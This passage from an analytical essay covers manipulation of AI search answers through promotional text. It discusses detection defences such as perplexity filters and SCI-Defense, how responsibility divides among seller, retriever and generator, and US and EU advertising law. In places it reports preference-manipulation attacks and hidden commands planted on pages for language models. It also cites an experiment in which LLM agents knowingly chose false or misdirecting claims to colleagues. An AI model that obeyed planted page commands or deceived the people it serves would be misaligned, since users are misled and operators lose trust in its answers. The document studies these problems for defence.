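The proportional rule would be harder to exploit if the engine counted only trusted sources. Wen and colleagues suggest trust scores that reward open contributors, and lower rankings for sources that hide commercial influence. A score based on past errors would not catch selective truth, because a site that publishes only accurate praise has no errors. Scores for whole sites also benefit anyone who can post there, and agencies already choose platforms that engines cite often.

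Reputation weighting also favours whoever is already well known. Links and press coverage build up with age and money, so a large furniture brand has far more of both than a hobbyist who spent a year testing chairs. The startups that ChatGPT recognized by name but seldom mentioned in searches for a type of product would probably appear even less often. An engine could instead rate testers by how often their findings held up, but most small testers, and all new ones, have no such record.

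### Why accurate promotional text passes the usual checks

Operators can also screen the text before the generator uses it. Fact-checking doesn't help with ErgoChair's page, since every sentence on it is true. Two research systems also screen evidence: Self-RAG trains a model to criticize what it retrieves, and Oreo removes noise from retrieved text. Wen and colleagues similarly point out that both mainly target errors and unsafe content.

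Another defence marks retrieved text as material to read and trains the generator never to obey commands in it. This addresses a real weakness, since Martinez reports that preference manipulation attacks raised the recommendation rate of a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. But the defence has no effect on a page that contains no commands.

Perplexity filters measure how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model typically gives each next word a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20. Computer-optimized strings meant to sway a model often look like gibberish and score much higher, so a filter can drop anything above a limit. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured perplexity for 15 ways of promoting an item, using 729 items. This benchmark is unrelated to the question set of the same name from the first GEO paper. The computer-optimized strings multiplied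 the perplexity of an item's description by 1.6 to 9, while all the methods in the main results that produced fluent text lowered it.

A perplexity filter is more likely to flag a small seller's clumsy but honest text than an agency's polished version. The strings it does catch were also the weakest attacks, gaining 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale where 1 means moving from last place to first. The six best rewriting styles gained 0.08 to 0.13.

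Nimase and colleagues also tested two filters. One was a list of promotional words and phrases, such as "best" and "top choice", and the other used a language model to judge whether a description was meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. Each flagged 6% of the original descriptions. The language model caught about three quarters of the rewrites that added quotations or statistics, but only 10% of those that adopted an authoritative tone. Together, the filters flagged 10% of the originals, and the authoritative rewrites still kept more than half of their gain.

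### Detecting text that argues

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looks for persuasion instead of falsehood. In one example, generated text moved an engine hose from tenth place to first by describing a buyer who had tried several hoses, naming the rivals that failed, and ending with a recommendation.

SCI-Defense has a language model score each candidate from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, appeals to popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and reasoning that leads the reader to a verdict. Plain facts, such as a single safety certificate, should score low. The five scores *s*₁ to *s*₅ are then combined as

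$$S = \max\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j s_j,\; b(m)\Big), \qquad b(m) = 0.5 + 0.6\,(m - 0.65) \text{ if } m \ge 0.65, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

The weights *w* add up to 1, and *m* is the highest of the five scores. Any candidate with *S* of at least 0.55 goes to the bottom of the ranking. The judge scores in tenths. A top score of 0.7 gives an *S* of only 0.53, but 0.8 gives 0.59, so in practice one device scoring 0.8 is enough to demote a candidate. Two checks that need less computation look for garbled strings and inflated relevance. The system records the reason for each flag so that a seller can contest it.

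The test used 576 queries, most of them for Amazon products, with about ten candidates each. For each query, an automated method wrote two promotional texts, one as step-by-step reasoning and one as a customer review, and kept revising them until the target ranked first or five rounds had passed. SCI-Defense caught 89.6% of the reasoning texts and 96.2% of the reviews, and flagged 1.2% of 5,754 original texts. The share of attacks that ended with the target in the top three fell from 57% to 6.7%. On ordinary web pages, where arguments sound less like a sales pitch, SCI-Defense caught only 50% of the reasoning texts and 77% of the reviews.

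The promotional texts were much longer than the originals, and a simple length limit did nearly as well. Yu and colleagues therefore cut the promotional texts to an ordinary length. The length limit then failed, but SCI-Defense at its normal setting hardly reduced their success either. These shortened texts still put the product in the top three 18% to 19% of the time, compared with about 7% for Amazon products without any attack. (One of the paper's affiliations is TopCited.ai, which already uses SCI-Defense.)

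Yu and colleagues also tested other kinds of promotional text. The last column of the table shows how often the text improved the product's rank.

| Kind of text | Flagged | Improved the rank |
|---|---|---|
| Fake popularity | 100% | 21% |
| Stacked endorsements | 100% | 19% |
| Added quotations | 70% | 13% |
| Amplified specifications | 31% | 19% |
| A gentle blend of persuasion | 26% | 22% |
| Search keywords worked into extra text | 25% | 37% |
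| Added statistics | 3% | 14% |
| A more confident tone | 2% | 13% |
| A list of every possible use | 1% | 18% |

The texts that got past SCI-Defense worked about as well as the ones it caught. Some of the texts that got past it are also the easiest to write truthfully. ErgoChair could list every room and job its chair suits, or every measurement of its frame, without making a false claim.

By design, the judge does not check whether a claim is true. ErgoChair's page, which plainly states the back support and the warranty, would score close to zero whether or not it mentioned the foam problem. An honest review such as "After a year the ErgoChair seat had gone flat and Rival B's had not, so buy Rival B" might score high because it criticizes a named competitor and leads to a verdict. The original texts in the test were product listings and short web passages, so the 1.2% error rate may not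 hold for independent reviews, which compare products and reach a conclusion.

Sellers may also learn to avoid the five devices. *Responsible Generative Engine Optimization* (Huang, Cheng and Zeng, 2026) proposes software that alters text to raise its rank while making it seem less manipulative and keeping its facts consistent. Such text could pass both a persuasion detector and a fact-checker.

### The honest sellers a filter would flag

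An error rate of around 1% sounds small, but most sellers are honest. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 small sellers with one listing each, and 1% of the listings contain manipulative text of the kind SCI-Defense catches best. On Amazon listings, it flagged 1.4% of the originals and about 98.8% of the attacks. It would therefore flag

- 0.014 × 99,000 = 1,386 honest sellers, and
- 0.988 × 1,000 = 988 manipulative ones.

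About 58% of the flagged sellers would be honest. If one listing in ten were manipulative, that share would drop to 11%. But SCI-Defense catches a more confident tone 2.1% of the time, so if the original 1,000 manipulators used only that tactic, it would flag 21 of them along with the same 1,386 honest sellers.

The judge gives the same text nearly the same score each time, so the same honest sellers would usually be ranked at the bottom. Yu and colleagues recommend that people review the flags. Reviewing the 2,374 flags in the first case would take about 400 hours at ten minutes each. A large company can pay someone to rewrite its page until it passes, but a small one may never learn why its orders stopped.

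The error rate could also be far higher in a market where nobody has tested the filter. Nimase and colleagues set their judge's threshold to flag 5% of the original descriptions in four collections of items, but the judge flagged 43% of those in a fifth collection. At that rate, the filter would flag 42,570 of the 99,000 honest sellers.

Martinez points out that looser filters also have a drawback, because they favour whoever can publish the most. He recommends judging a defence by the attacks it stops, its false alarms, and its effects on source diversity and competition.

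### Rewriting every page neutrally

An engine can counter manipulation without accusing anyone by having a language model rewrite every candidate in neutral language before ranking them. Yu and colleagues tested this method on 240 attacks and compared it with cutting each description to 500 characters and with SCI-Defense. The share of attacked products in the top three fell from 48.7% to 7.9% with rewriting, 5.0% with cutting and 0.4% with SCI-Defense. Rewriting and cutting pushed 4.0% and 4.5% of the honest listings out of the top three, respectively, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

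Rewriting did better than detection against milder promotion. It removed 35 of the 51 products that had reached the top three through added quotations, statistics and similar additions, while SCI-Defense removed only 10. Rewriting also removed 30 of the 44 products that had reached the top three through clearer or more fluent wording. Yu and colleagues count these removals as a loss to legitimate sellers. A buyer may disagree, since better wording doesn't improve the product.

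Neutral rewriting is one of the few defences that would change ErgoChair's page. If the page contains the phrase "a chair built to last, with a ten-year frame warranty", a rewrite might reduce it to "frame warranty: ten years", which no longer suggests that the seat will last as long as the frame. But rewriting can't add the foam problem, which the page omits. Cutting pages off at 500 characters could even hide the problem if an honest page mentions it only after that point.

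### Discounting the seller and naming the gaps

The generator could also give a seller's claims less weight than independent tests. In the thirty-test example, the reader learned almost nothing from five favourable tests that a seller had picked, so the right discount can be almost total. It depends on the claim, since ErgoChair is the best source on its own warranty terms but a poor one on the chair's comfort. Experiments with invented sources suggest that some current models would use information about a source's reliability well, while others would make little use of it. For Alice, even a perfect discount would change little, because the foam is also missing from the two honest reviews in her context.

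A note about missing evidence would help Alice more. The generator would need a list of what matters to buyers and an instruction to name anything on it that no page in the context covers. Her answer could then include the sentence "None of these pages describes more than a week of use." This requires no judgment about anyone's motives, and it works even though the page about the foam never reached the context. It also brings Alice closer to the buyer in Milgrom's model, who can tell when the salesman is withholding something, although she still wouldn't know whether the evidence exists.

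The notes also have drawbacks. Every answer leaves something out, so the notes could list many gaps, and readers would soon learn to skip a long list. New products and products from small sellers would get more notes than those from established brands, because fewer people have tested them.

It is unclear whether an instruction is enough to make generators reliably note missing evidence. Instructions reduced the slant in the JANUS experiment, but a warning didn't stop documents from lowering accuracy in the RAGuard tests. Both experiments concerned text the model had been given, whereas noting missing evidence requires the model to identify what that text leaves out.

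### What readers could see around the answer

Wen and colleagues propose that the interface include a short "Why this answer" panel and an "Alternative evidence" switch that shows the results of separately constructed searches. The switch could show Alice a page about the foam even if no one had flagged ErgoChair. But she would have to use it, and she has no reason to suspect the answer she already has. An engine could also publish all its candidate pages with their scores, but ErgoChair's firm would then learn exactly how far its page had fallen short. Wen and colleagues ask for only a general account of how engines select sources, which would reveal less.

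Wen and colleagues also want engines to label answers that rely on commercially connected sources. To avoid false alarms, a label would appear only when a page in the context or behind a key claim carries a clear signal, such as an affiliate link, sponsorship markup or funding data. These signals mostly come from publishers who are open about their income. The label would therefore appear on an answer that relies on a hobbyist who funds year-long tests through affiliate links, but not on one that relies on an agency's unmarked placement. Wen and colleagues warn that firms that hide their motives can outperform those that advertise openly, and the label might widen that gap.

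Labels can affect how much people trust a source. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people found scientific studies less credible after learning they were privately funded. But a funding source is only a rough guide to whether a claim is true, and it gives Alice no information about the foam. Wen and colleagues accept that too many labels could backfire. They suggest adding a brief note that a commercial tie doesn't make a claim wrong, and testing the labels' wording and placement before anyone relies on them.

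An engine could also warn readers about AI answers in general. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a warning that language models may present information selectively and emphasize one side. A more specific version added which side the model had been instructed to argue for. An AI search engine can rarely give the specific version because it doesn't know who has influenced its sources. The general version makes readers more suspicious of every answer, including fair ones. As in the thirty-test example, even a little suspicion can sharply lower a reader's confidence, which is a mistake when the evidence really is a random sample.

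## Who is responsible: the author, the retriever or the generator

Alice would not have believed that the chair lasts if ErgoChair's page had included one more honest sentence, if the retriever had searched one page further, or if the generator had noted that nobody in its sources had used the chair for more than a week. Each of the three can blame the other two for their omissions. Whether any of them did wrong is a separate question from whether any of them broke the law.

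### Four questions about one false belief

Suppose ErgoChair has learned about the foam problem from returned chairs. A hobbyist has published a year-long test that reports the problem, but the page ranked just below the cut-off. Different companies run the retriever and the generator. "Who is responsible?" can then mean at least four questions, and the answers differ.

| | Helped cause the belief? | Could have prevented it? | Knew about the foam? | Asserted anything? |
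|---|---|---|---|---|
| ErgoChair | Yes, by leaving out the foam | Yes, with one sentence | Yes | Its own page, which is true |
| Retriever's operator | Yes, by cutting off the year-long test | Yes, with a wider search | No, though its index held the test | Nothing |
| Generator's operator | Yes, by not mentioning how short the reviews were | Yes, with a note | No, though its model may have learned of it in training | The answer, on some views |
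| Alice | Yes, by drawing the conclusion | Perhaps, with another question | No | Nothing |

The two people who reviewed the chair after a week show why it helps to keep these questions apart. Their praise helped cause Alice's belief, because an answer that cited only the retailer would have been less convincing. But they couldn't have known about the foam, so nobody would blame them.

*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) gives a standard account of blame that uses the first three questions. On this account, people are morally responsible for an outcome to the extent that they helped cause it, by something they did or failed to do, and didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. The account doesn't require assertion, so a party can be to blame for Alice's belief without having told her anything.

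### What the author left out

ErgoChair was the only party that knew about the foam, and it could have solved the problem by adding a sentence. It also wanted buyers to think the chair would last, since that makes them more likely to buy it.

In the retailer's defence, everyone expects a sales page to praise the product, and visitors to ErgoChair's own site know whose page they are reading and can discount the praise. The retailer didn't see Alice's question or write the reply. The engine took two sentences from an advertisement and presented them as advice.

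That defence is fair for a retailer that only publishes a page. It's much weaker for one that hires a firm to get the page into AI answers, because that retailer paid for the change of setting that ErgoChair blames on the engine. The retailer is more responsible if it put the frame warranty at the top to suggest that the whole chair is durable, and more responsible still if the hired firm published the text through an account that looks independent.

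The agency may not know about the foam, but if it never asks its clients about known defects, its ignorance may be negligent. In Thompson's account, an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that particular mistake, if the executive foresaw that mistakes of that kind were probable. An agency can likewise expect some clients to keep quiet about faults. It might reply that ErgoChair would have hired another agency anyway. Thompson rejects this excuse because every other agency could use it too, and then nobody would be responsible.

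### What the retriever cut off

The retriever's operator did not tell Alice anything. It ranked pages by how well they matched the query, applied the same rules to every seller, and had to limit how many pages it returned. If Alice had seen an ordinary list of links, few people would blame the search company for ranking a page eleventh, since she could have scrolled down to it.

However, the selection misled her, and the operator controls the selection. The operator is also the only party that can see both the selected and the rejected pages. The complaint is about a foreseeable effect, so the operator can't answer it by saying that it had no wish to favour ErgoChair. Search companies know that sellers write pages to match queries, and have spam policies because of it. A company that supplies results to a generator also knows that the reader of an answer can't scroll down to the eleventh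 result, so a cut-off that does little harm in a list can do more harm in an answer.

The operator could argue that finding the year-long test might have changed nothing, since the generator could have ignored it. But under Thompson's causal condition, an omission still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient cause. Otherwise, if two parties each failed badly enough to mislead Alice, each could use the other's failure as an excuse.

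How much blame the operator deserves depends on what it could reasonably have done. It can't check every page on the web for omissions, but it could run one more search for problems with a product before its system recommends it. That search would take little extra work and might well have found the test.

### What the generator did with its pages

If someone gave a human researcher ten pages and asked her to recommend a chair, we would blame her not for missing an eleventh page but for writing as if she had surveyed the market when nobody in those pages had used the chair for more than a week, because she could see that limitation herself.

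The same distinction applies to the generator's operator. The operator can fairly say that its model relied on the pages it received, and that critics have spent years asking for answers that stay faithful to their sources. This defence excuses the missing foam but not the missing note about the length of the reviews, because that information was in the context. It also fails if the generator slants the wording itself, as models with a goal did in the JANUS experiment.

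Missing information about how long an office chair lasts is one of the few gaps an answer should mention, because buyers usually expect to use the chair for years. The operator's best reply is that every answer has gaps and that listing them all would make it useless, which justifies leaving out details such as colours and delivery times. The operator also presents the answer under its own name as a reply to Alice's question, and invites her to rely on it instead of reading the pages.

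### What the model may have learned in training

If the hobbyist's test was in the generator's training data, the generator had some information about the foam and left it out, which looks worse than never having had it.

An auditor would first have to establish that the information was available to the model. The auditor could turn search off and ask the model 20 times how long ErgoChair's seat lasts. If 18 of the answers mention that it goes flat within a year, the model could probably have included the warning. Asking directly whether the seat goes flat is a weaker test because a model may answer yes for any chair, so an auditor who does this should ask the same question about rival chairs.

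If the information was available, the generator's operator could have prevented the false belief even though the retriever had failed, which makes the operator somewhat more responsible. But the operator did not necessarily know the information. Its staff may never have heard of ErgoChair, and the company is in much the same position as one with an unread complaint in its archive. The staff do know how they instructed the model, however. If they told it to answer only from retrieved pages, they could have predicted that it would sometimes withhold a warning it could have given.

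Operators have good reason to give such an instruction, because what a model learned in training may be out of date. If ErgoChair changed its foam last spring, the warning would be false and unfair to the seller. But retrieved pages can also make a model less accurate, as they did in the RAGuard tests. The model could write "Earlier reports described the seat going flat, but none of these pages covers long-term use," which would warn Alice without claiming that the problem remains. An operator that forbids even this sentence is more responsible for what its model leaves out.

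The omission is more troubling if the model considered the foam and decided against mentioning it. Models sometimes reason this way in other settings. In *Trilemma* (2026), language-model agents played employees whose goals and confidential information conflicted with being truthful to colleagues. In two published examples, an agent recognised that a claim would be a contradiction, then decided that the framing was truthful or defensible. Adding a paragraph that asked for honesty made no clear difference. With it, 28 agents made false claims and 38 misdirected their colleagues, compared with 30 and 34 without it. Alice's generator has no secret to keep, so we can't tell from the experiment how often this happens in search, but the results suggest that an operator can't discharge its duty just by telling the model to be honest.

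### Whether anyone asserts the answer

Alice would naturally say that ChatGPT told her the chair was comfortable. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can tell anybody anything.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, developers arguably build chatbots partly to be informative. Second, people object when a chatbot presents a falsehood as fact, but not when it writes a story. Third, chatbots can defend a statement, give reasons for it and withdraw it when someone shows that it is wrong, much as people do.

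On the other side, a chatbot may not understand its words, may have no beliefs or intentions, and may be unable to track what its listener thinks. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) develops the last objection, arguing that language models can't learn or understand causal relations and so can't understand other minds. This argument depends on a disputed premise about what models can learn.

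*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) focuses on accountability. They think a speaker must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and that the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement but not the second, because losing credibility isn't bad for it. They compare it to a thermometer that recalibrates after enough presses of a complaint button, although the complaints do it no harm. In AI search, though, the operator has a great deal to lose if people stop trusting its answers, so it meets the second requirement even if its model doesn't.

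This is a reason to treat the model as a proxy through which the operator makes the assertion. Williams and Bayne trace the idea to Philip Nickel, whose example is a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She says the words, but the request is his. The comparison is imperfect because the father decided what to ask for, whereas nobody at the search company decided to say anything about ErgoChair. Williams and Bayne similarly object that a chatbot often has no obvious person behind it. They reject the proxy view and propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions", a category they base on how people develop the ability to assert. Marsili, a philosopher at the Spanish university UNED, also takes a middle position, that models assert in one sense but not in another, because their output meets different conceptions of assertion to different degrees.

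In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that the proxy view leaves nobody responsible for some statements. He imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that is still learning about its owner. If it wrongly says the sun is shining, he thinks resenting Amazon would be out of place, because the company openly described the device as fallible. But if the errors continue for months after the device should have learned better, Amazon has sold a defective product.

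Löhr's argument is weaker for AI search. The Alexa he describes changes in its owner's home, beyond Amazon's control. A search operator runs the same product for everyone, can test it on thousands of questions and can change its instructions overnight. Even on Löhr's own terms, an omission that recurs across thousands of answers looks more like a product defect than a stray remark.

Someone can mislead without asserting anything, for example by turning a road sign round, so the operators' responsibility for Alice's belief doesn't depend on whether a model can assert. Assertion matters more for who vouches for a claim. If the answer reads "According to ErgoChair, the frame has a ten-year warranty", the retailer remains answerable for the claim. Without the attribution, Alice can reasonably expect the operator to vouch for the warranty.

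### When one company runs both parts

Google runs both the search systems and the language model behind AI Overviews. If one company runs both parts of Alice's engine, it loses the best excuse that each separate operator would have. It can't say that it only selected pages, because it also wrote the answer from them, and it can't say that it relied on the pages it received, because it supplied them. It can also compare the answer with the pages it left out, which neither separate operator could do alone.

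The company still has no particular wish to sell ErgoChair's chairs, and it may not know about the foam. One of its teams may work on ranking and another on the model, each judged by its own scores. But the company chose that division, and it could assign someone to check the ranking and the model together.

When different companies operate the retriever and the generator, a contract between them doesn't by itself release either from responsibility. The generator's operator chooses its search provider and can request more pages, or searches that look for problems. If it buys the cheapest results and never checks what they leave out, it is relying on them carelessly.

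### Alice's own share

Alice could have asked how long the seat lasts before spending several hundred dollars. If she had opened the links, she could also have noticed that both reviewers had used the chair for only a week.

However, she had no particular reason to suspect the seat, and she used the engine so that she wouldn't have to read the pages. Wen and colleagues describe her as seeking neutral advice, while the retailer wants sales and the hired firm wants exposure. Of the three, only she doesn't know about this contest. It would be harsh to call her careless for trusting the service as its operator encourages her to.

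Responsibility depends partly on who the reader is. An office manager who orders 400 chairs based on one AI answer has failed at part of her job, but her carelessness doesn't excuse ErgoChair's silence.

### Honest parts and a misleading whole

The author, the retriever and the generator could all pass the usual checks on their own part and still mislead Alice. Each of them can leave sentences out of a balanced list of true statements. The remaining statements are still true, but together they may be badly unbalanced.

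Small imbalances also build up. Suppose there are ten favourable and ten unfavourable facts about a chair, and that the author, the retriever and the generator each keep 80% of the favourable facts that reach them and 50% of the unfavourable ones. After one step, about 8 favourable and 5 unfavourable facts remain, so 62% are favourable. After three steps, the averages are

$$10 \times 0.8^3 = 5.12 \quad\text{and}\quad 10 \times 0.5^3 = 1.25,$$

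and about 80% are favourable. Someone who checked each party separately might accept a move from 50% to 62% as ordinary emphasis, but few would accept 80% in the answer.

An answer can also be more honest than its parts. If the year-long test reaches the generator, ErgoChair's one-sided page may do no harm, because an answer that draws on both can be fair. This gives sellers a tempting excuse for one-sided pages, since each can assume that the engine will find the other side. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the balance of the finished answer, because no set of rules about the separate parts can guarantee it.

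### Dividing the cause

It is possible to put numbers on how much each party contributed. A method published by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in 1953 divides a joint result among those who produced it. Imagine that the parties' failures occur one at a time. Each failure gets credit for the difference it makes when it arrives, and the method averages that credit over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(\text{failures up to and including } i) - v(\text{failures before } i)\big].$$

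Here *n* is the number of parties, and *v* is 1 if that set of failures is enough to mislead the reader and 0 if it isn't.

In Alice's case, ErgoChair failed to mention the foam, the retriever missed the year-long test, and the generator did not say that the reviews it used covered only a week. Any one of these pieces of information would have been enough to warn her, so she was misled only because all three were missing.

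Suppose the generator is expected only to report the year-long test if it receives the test, not to note gaps. Suppose also that an honest page from ErgoChair would always lead to a warning, because the answer draws heavily on that page. ErgoChair's steering then needs only one other failure to work: either the retriever misses the test, or the generator receives it and leaves it out.

The table lists the six possible orders and shows whose failure completes the deception in each case.

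| Order of failures | If it takes all three | If it takes the author and either other party |
|---|---|---|
| Author, retriever, generator | Generator | Retriever |
| Author, generator, retriever | Retriever | Generator |
| Retriever, author, generator | Generator | Author |
| Generator, author, retriever | Retriever | Author |
| Retriever, generator, author | Author | Author |
| Generator, retriever, author | Author | Author |

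If the deception requires failures by the author, the retriever and the generator, each party's failure completes it in two of the six orders in which the failures can be added, so each party gets 1/3 of the responsibility. If the author's failure and one other are enough, the author's failure completes the deception in four orders and each of the others does in one, so the author gets 2/3 and the retriever and generator get 1/6 each.

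These are shares of the cause, not of blame. They would be the same if ErgoChair had never heard of the foam problem, although its conduct would then be innocent. They also depend on what we expect of each party. The generator's share fell from 1/3 to 1/6 because we stopped expecting it to note gaps, so its operator could halve that share by announcing that noting gaps isn't the generator's job.

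The shares also depend on the number of parties, so a merger changes them even if nobody behaves differently. If one company runs both the retriever and the generator, the calculation has only two parties. Both are necessary, so each gets 1/2. The company's share is then lower than the combined 2/3 of two separate operators in the first case, and higher than their combined 1/3 in the second.

The clearest reason for caution is that the calculation can assign Alice, who trusted the answer, as much responsibility as ErgoChair, the seller that kept quiet about the foam. If she would have escaped the false belief by asking one more question, she joins the second case as a fourth party whose failure is necessary. The shares then become 5/12 for ErgoChair, 5/12 for Alice, and 1/12 for each operator.

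An auditor could still use the shares to find which repair would prevent the most false beliefs, whoever is to blame. The auditor would prepare eight versions of the answer, one for each combination of the three failures, and measure how many readers each version misleads.

### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980) raised a similar difficulty about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. He calls this the problem of many hands. People often respond by blaming whoever is at the top, or by blaming everyone collectively. He thinks both responses distort what responsibility means, and that it's better to ask what each person caused, knew and could have done differently.

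In a later essay, Thompson recommends describing the outcome as precisely as possible. "Alice bought a bad chair" has many causes. "The retailer's page included praise for the frame but nothing about the seat" points to ErgoChair and perhaps its agency. "No search was aimed at finding problems" points to whoever designs the searches, and "the answer left out the fact that its reviews covered a week" points to the generator's operator. Each party can then be responsible for part of what went wrong without having to answer for all of it.

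On these facts, ErgoChair deserves most of the blame for Alice's false belief, because it alone knew about the foam and wanted her not to know. The operators bear more responsibility when the same thing happens to thousands of buyers with thousands of products, because no single retailer causes that pattern or could stop it.

Thompson accepts that blaming individuals has a limit. A missing sentence, a page that narrowly missed the cut-off and an absent note are all small faults. But they could lead a great many people who ask about office chairs to buy seats that go flat, and the harm can be out of proportion to anything one person did.

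Thompson asks who can change the arrangement. He proposes that an organisation name particular people to monitor how its parts work together and correct them, so that everyone knows whom to blame next time. These people need to be independent and know the organisation well. These requirements conflict because the best information often comes from insiders with friends to protect. He admits it is ironic to address the problem of many hands by adding more people, though their duties would be better defined.

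For AI search, this could mean a team that sees both the rejected pages and the finished answers, and whose pay doesn't depend on how many people use the product. Outside auditors are more independent but can't see the rejected pages. The proposal is harder to carry out when the retriever and the generator belong to different companies, because no one is in charge of both.

Monitoring also affects responsibility because it changes what the operator knows. Until someone measures how often answers leave out known defects, the operator can plead ignorance with some justification. It loses that defence once it has the figures, even if an outsider sent them. Thompson criticises the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for explaining the failures without judging any individual's part in them. An audit that concluded only that AI search is complicated would have the same weakness.

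### Two published lines between optimization and manipulation

Researchers have already tried to define how far authors may go in optimizing their pages. Wen and colleagues, who distinguish benign from malicious actors, and Martinez, who proposes four tests, both accept that authors may seek exposure but rule out invented evidence and commands to the model. Martinez also requires a rewrite to preserve the page's qualifications, disclose its commercial intent and invent no faults in competitors.

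The table applies both lines to pages in which every statement is true.

| What the seller does | Martinez's tests | Wen and colleagues' distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a product page that never mentions the foam | Passes | Benign |
| Deletes a warning about the foam from an existing page | Fails on preservation | Benign, if only the remaining sentences count |
| Ranks chairs on its own site by the two criteria it wins | Passes | Benign |
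| Publishes the same ranking through an account that looks like a news outlet | Fails on disclosure | Benign |
| Publishes 20 signed, accurate pages about one favourable test | Passes, page by page | Benign |
| Reports a rival's real product recall but not its own | Passes | Benign |

Martinez's standard is stricter. It rules out the deleted warning and the disguised ranking, and under it a rewrite doesn't count as honest merely because it reads well. But his tests apply to one page at a time, so they can miss the combined effect of a campaign of 20 accurate pages.

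Wen and colleagues add that malicious actors pursue exposure "without regard to product quality or informational integrity". Someone could stretch that phrase to cover ErgoChair's silence, but all their examples involve fabrication or commands to the model. Elsewhere they treat undisclosed commercial influence as a risk in its own right and want platforms to penalise it. They therefore object to the disguised ranking, but that objection isn't part of their distinction between benign and malicious actors.

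Both distinctions can also condemn someone who means well. If the hobbyist hid a line on his page that asked language models to mention his durability results, he would fail Martinez's test for hidden commands and count as malicious under the other distinction, although he only wanted to give buyers a true warning. There is still a good case for forbidding hidden commands, since an engine can't tell his motives from a seller's.

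Martinez suggests that a standard could certify that a rewrite preserves facts, keeps its sources, stays readable and adds no instructions to the model. ErgoChair's page could qualify, and buyers might trust the page more if the retailer displayed the certificate.

A fifth test, whether the page invites a conclusion that its author knows to be false, would catch more of these cases. ErgoChair would fail if it used the frame warranty to suggest that the whole chair lasts, and so would the seller that reported only its rival's recall. A page that discussed lumbar support and suggested nothing about durability would pass, which seems right, because no page can list everything. The test depends on what the author knows, so an engine couldn't apply it from the text alone, but a journalist or investigator with access to ErgoChair's returns could.

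## Legal and platform rules for true but misleading answers

For decades, courts and regulators have applied something close to a test of whether a page invites a conclusion its author knows to be false. Advertising law in the United States, the European Union and China can apply to a seller who never states a falsehood. The law's power over operators of AI search engines is much less clear, partly because most cases so far concern answers that were false rather than misleading.

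### Half-truths and silence

In *Junius Construction v. Cohen*, a New York case of 1931, a seller of land mentioned two planned roads near the property but not a third that might cut it in half. The court did not decide whether he had to mention roads at all, but it held that once he began to list them, he could not list only the unimportant ones.

The US Supreme Court relied on the same distinction in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil, and an international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel threatened demand for it. Investors said the company had not disclosed this risk, and its shares fell by about 41% when it reported losing storage business. They argued that this silence was fraud because a separate regulation required companies to disclose such trends. The Court unanimously held that the anti-fraud rule covers half-truths, which are statements that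 mislead because of what they leave out, but not pure omissions. Justice Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

The Court sent the case back to the appeals court without deciding when a statement counts as a half-truth. The ruling interprets securities law and doesn't govern chair advertisements, but its distinction between silence and half-truths is useful for them too. The retailer is like the child who says nothing if ErgoChair's page discusses only lumbar support, but like the child who mentions dessert if the page has the heading "Built to last" above the ten-year frame warranty.

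### What a seller may leave out

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act similarly prohibits deceptive practices. The FTC's 1983 policy statement defines a representation or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. The FTC and the courts judge an advertisement by its net impression, the message a reader takes from the whole advertisement.

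A cigarette case shows how advertising can deceive with selected facts. In 1942, *Reader's Digest* published tests of several brands and concluded that the differences in nicotine and tar were too small to matter. Old Gold had the lowest figures, and its maker, P. Lorillard, advertised that. The figures were accurate, but in 1950 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's order against the advertisements, writing that "To tell less than the whole truth is a well known method of deception." ErgoChair would be in much the same position if it quoted a tester's praise for the lumbar support but left out his conclusion that the seat doesn't last.

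Complete silence is harder to challenge legally. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC considered a manufacturer that had failed to warn adequately that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors. It decided that this was not deceptive, because silence doesn't usually convey a particular message, although offering a product for sale does imply that it is fit for ordinary use. The FTC did find the failure to warn unfair, which requires substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Many small losses can add up to substantial harm, so a seat that fails thousands of buyers might meet that requirement, though one that disappoints a few probably would not.

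Alice can't sue under Section 5, because only the FTC enforces it, though many states let consumers sue under their own laws. ErgoChair's rivals can use the federal Lanham Act, which covers misleading as well as false advertising. When a claim is literally true, they generally need evidence that it misled people, usually a survey with a control group. Courts have often accepted a difference of around 20 percentage points between the two groups. The invented experiment in which leaving out the foam changed readers' expectations by 45 points would be strong evidence if its subjects had read ErgoChair's own advertising rather than the engine's answer, which somebody else wrote.

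The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is more explicit about true statements. Under Article 6, a practice is misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer about the product and change a buying decision, "even if the information is factually correct". Under Article 7, it can also be misleading to omit material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, allowing for the limits of the medium. Those limits probably wouldn't excuse leaving out the foam on a web page, which has room to mention it. Under the directive, the average consumer is reasonably observant and the test isn't statistical, so a national court can decide without a survey.

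Since 27 September 2026, Article 6 has also expressly included durability in its list of characteristics. On the same date, the EU introduced a label for long guarantees, available only for those that cover the entire product. ErgoChair's warranty would not qualify because it covers only the frame, and it misled Alice for much the same reason.

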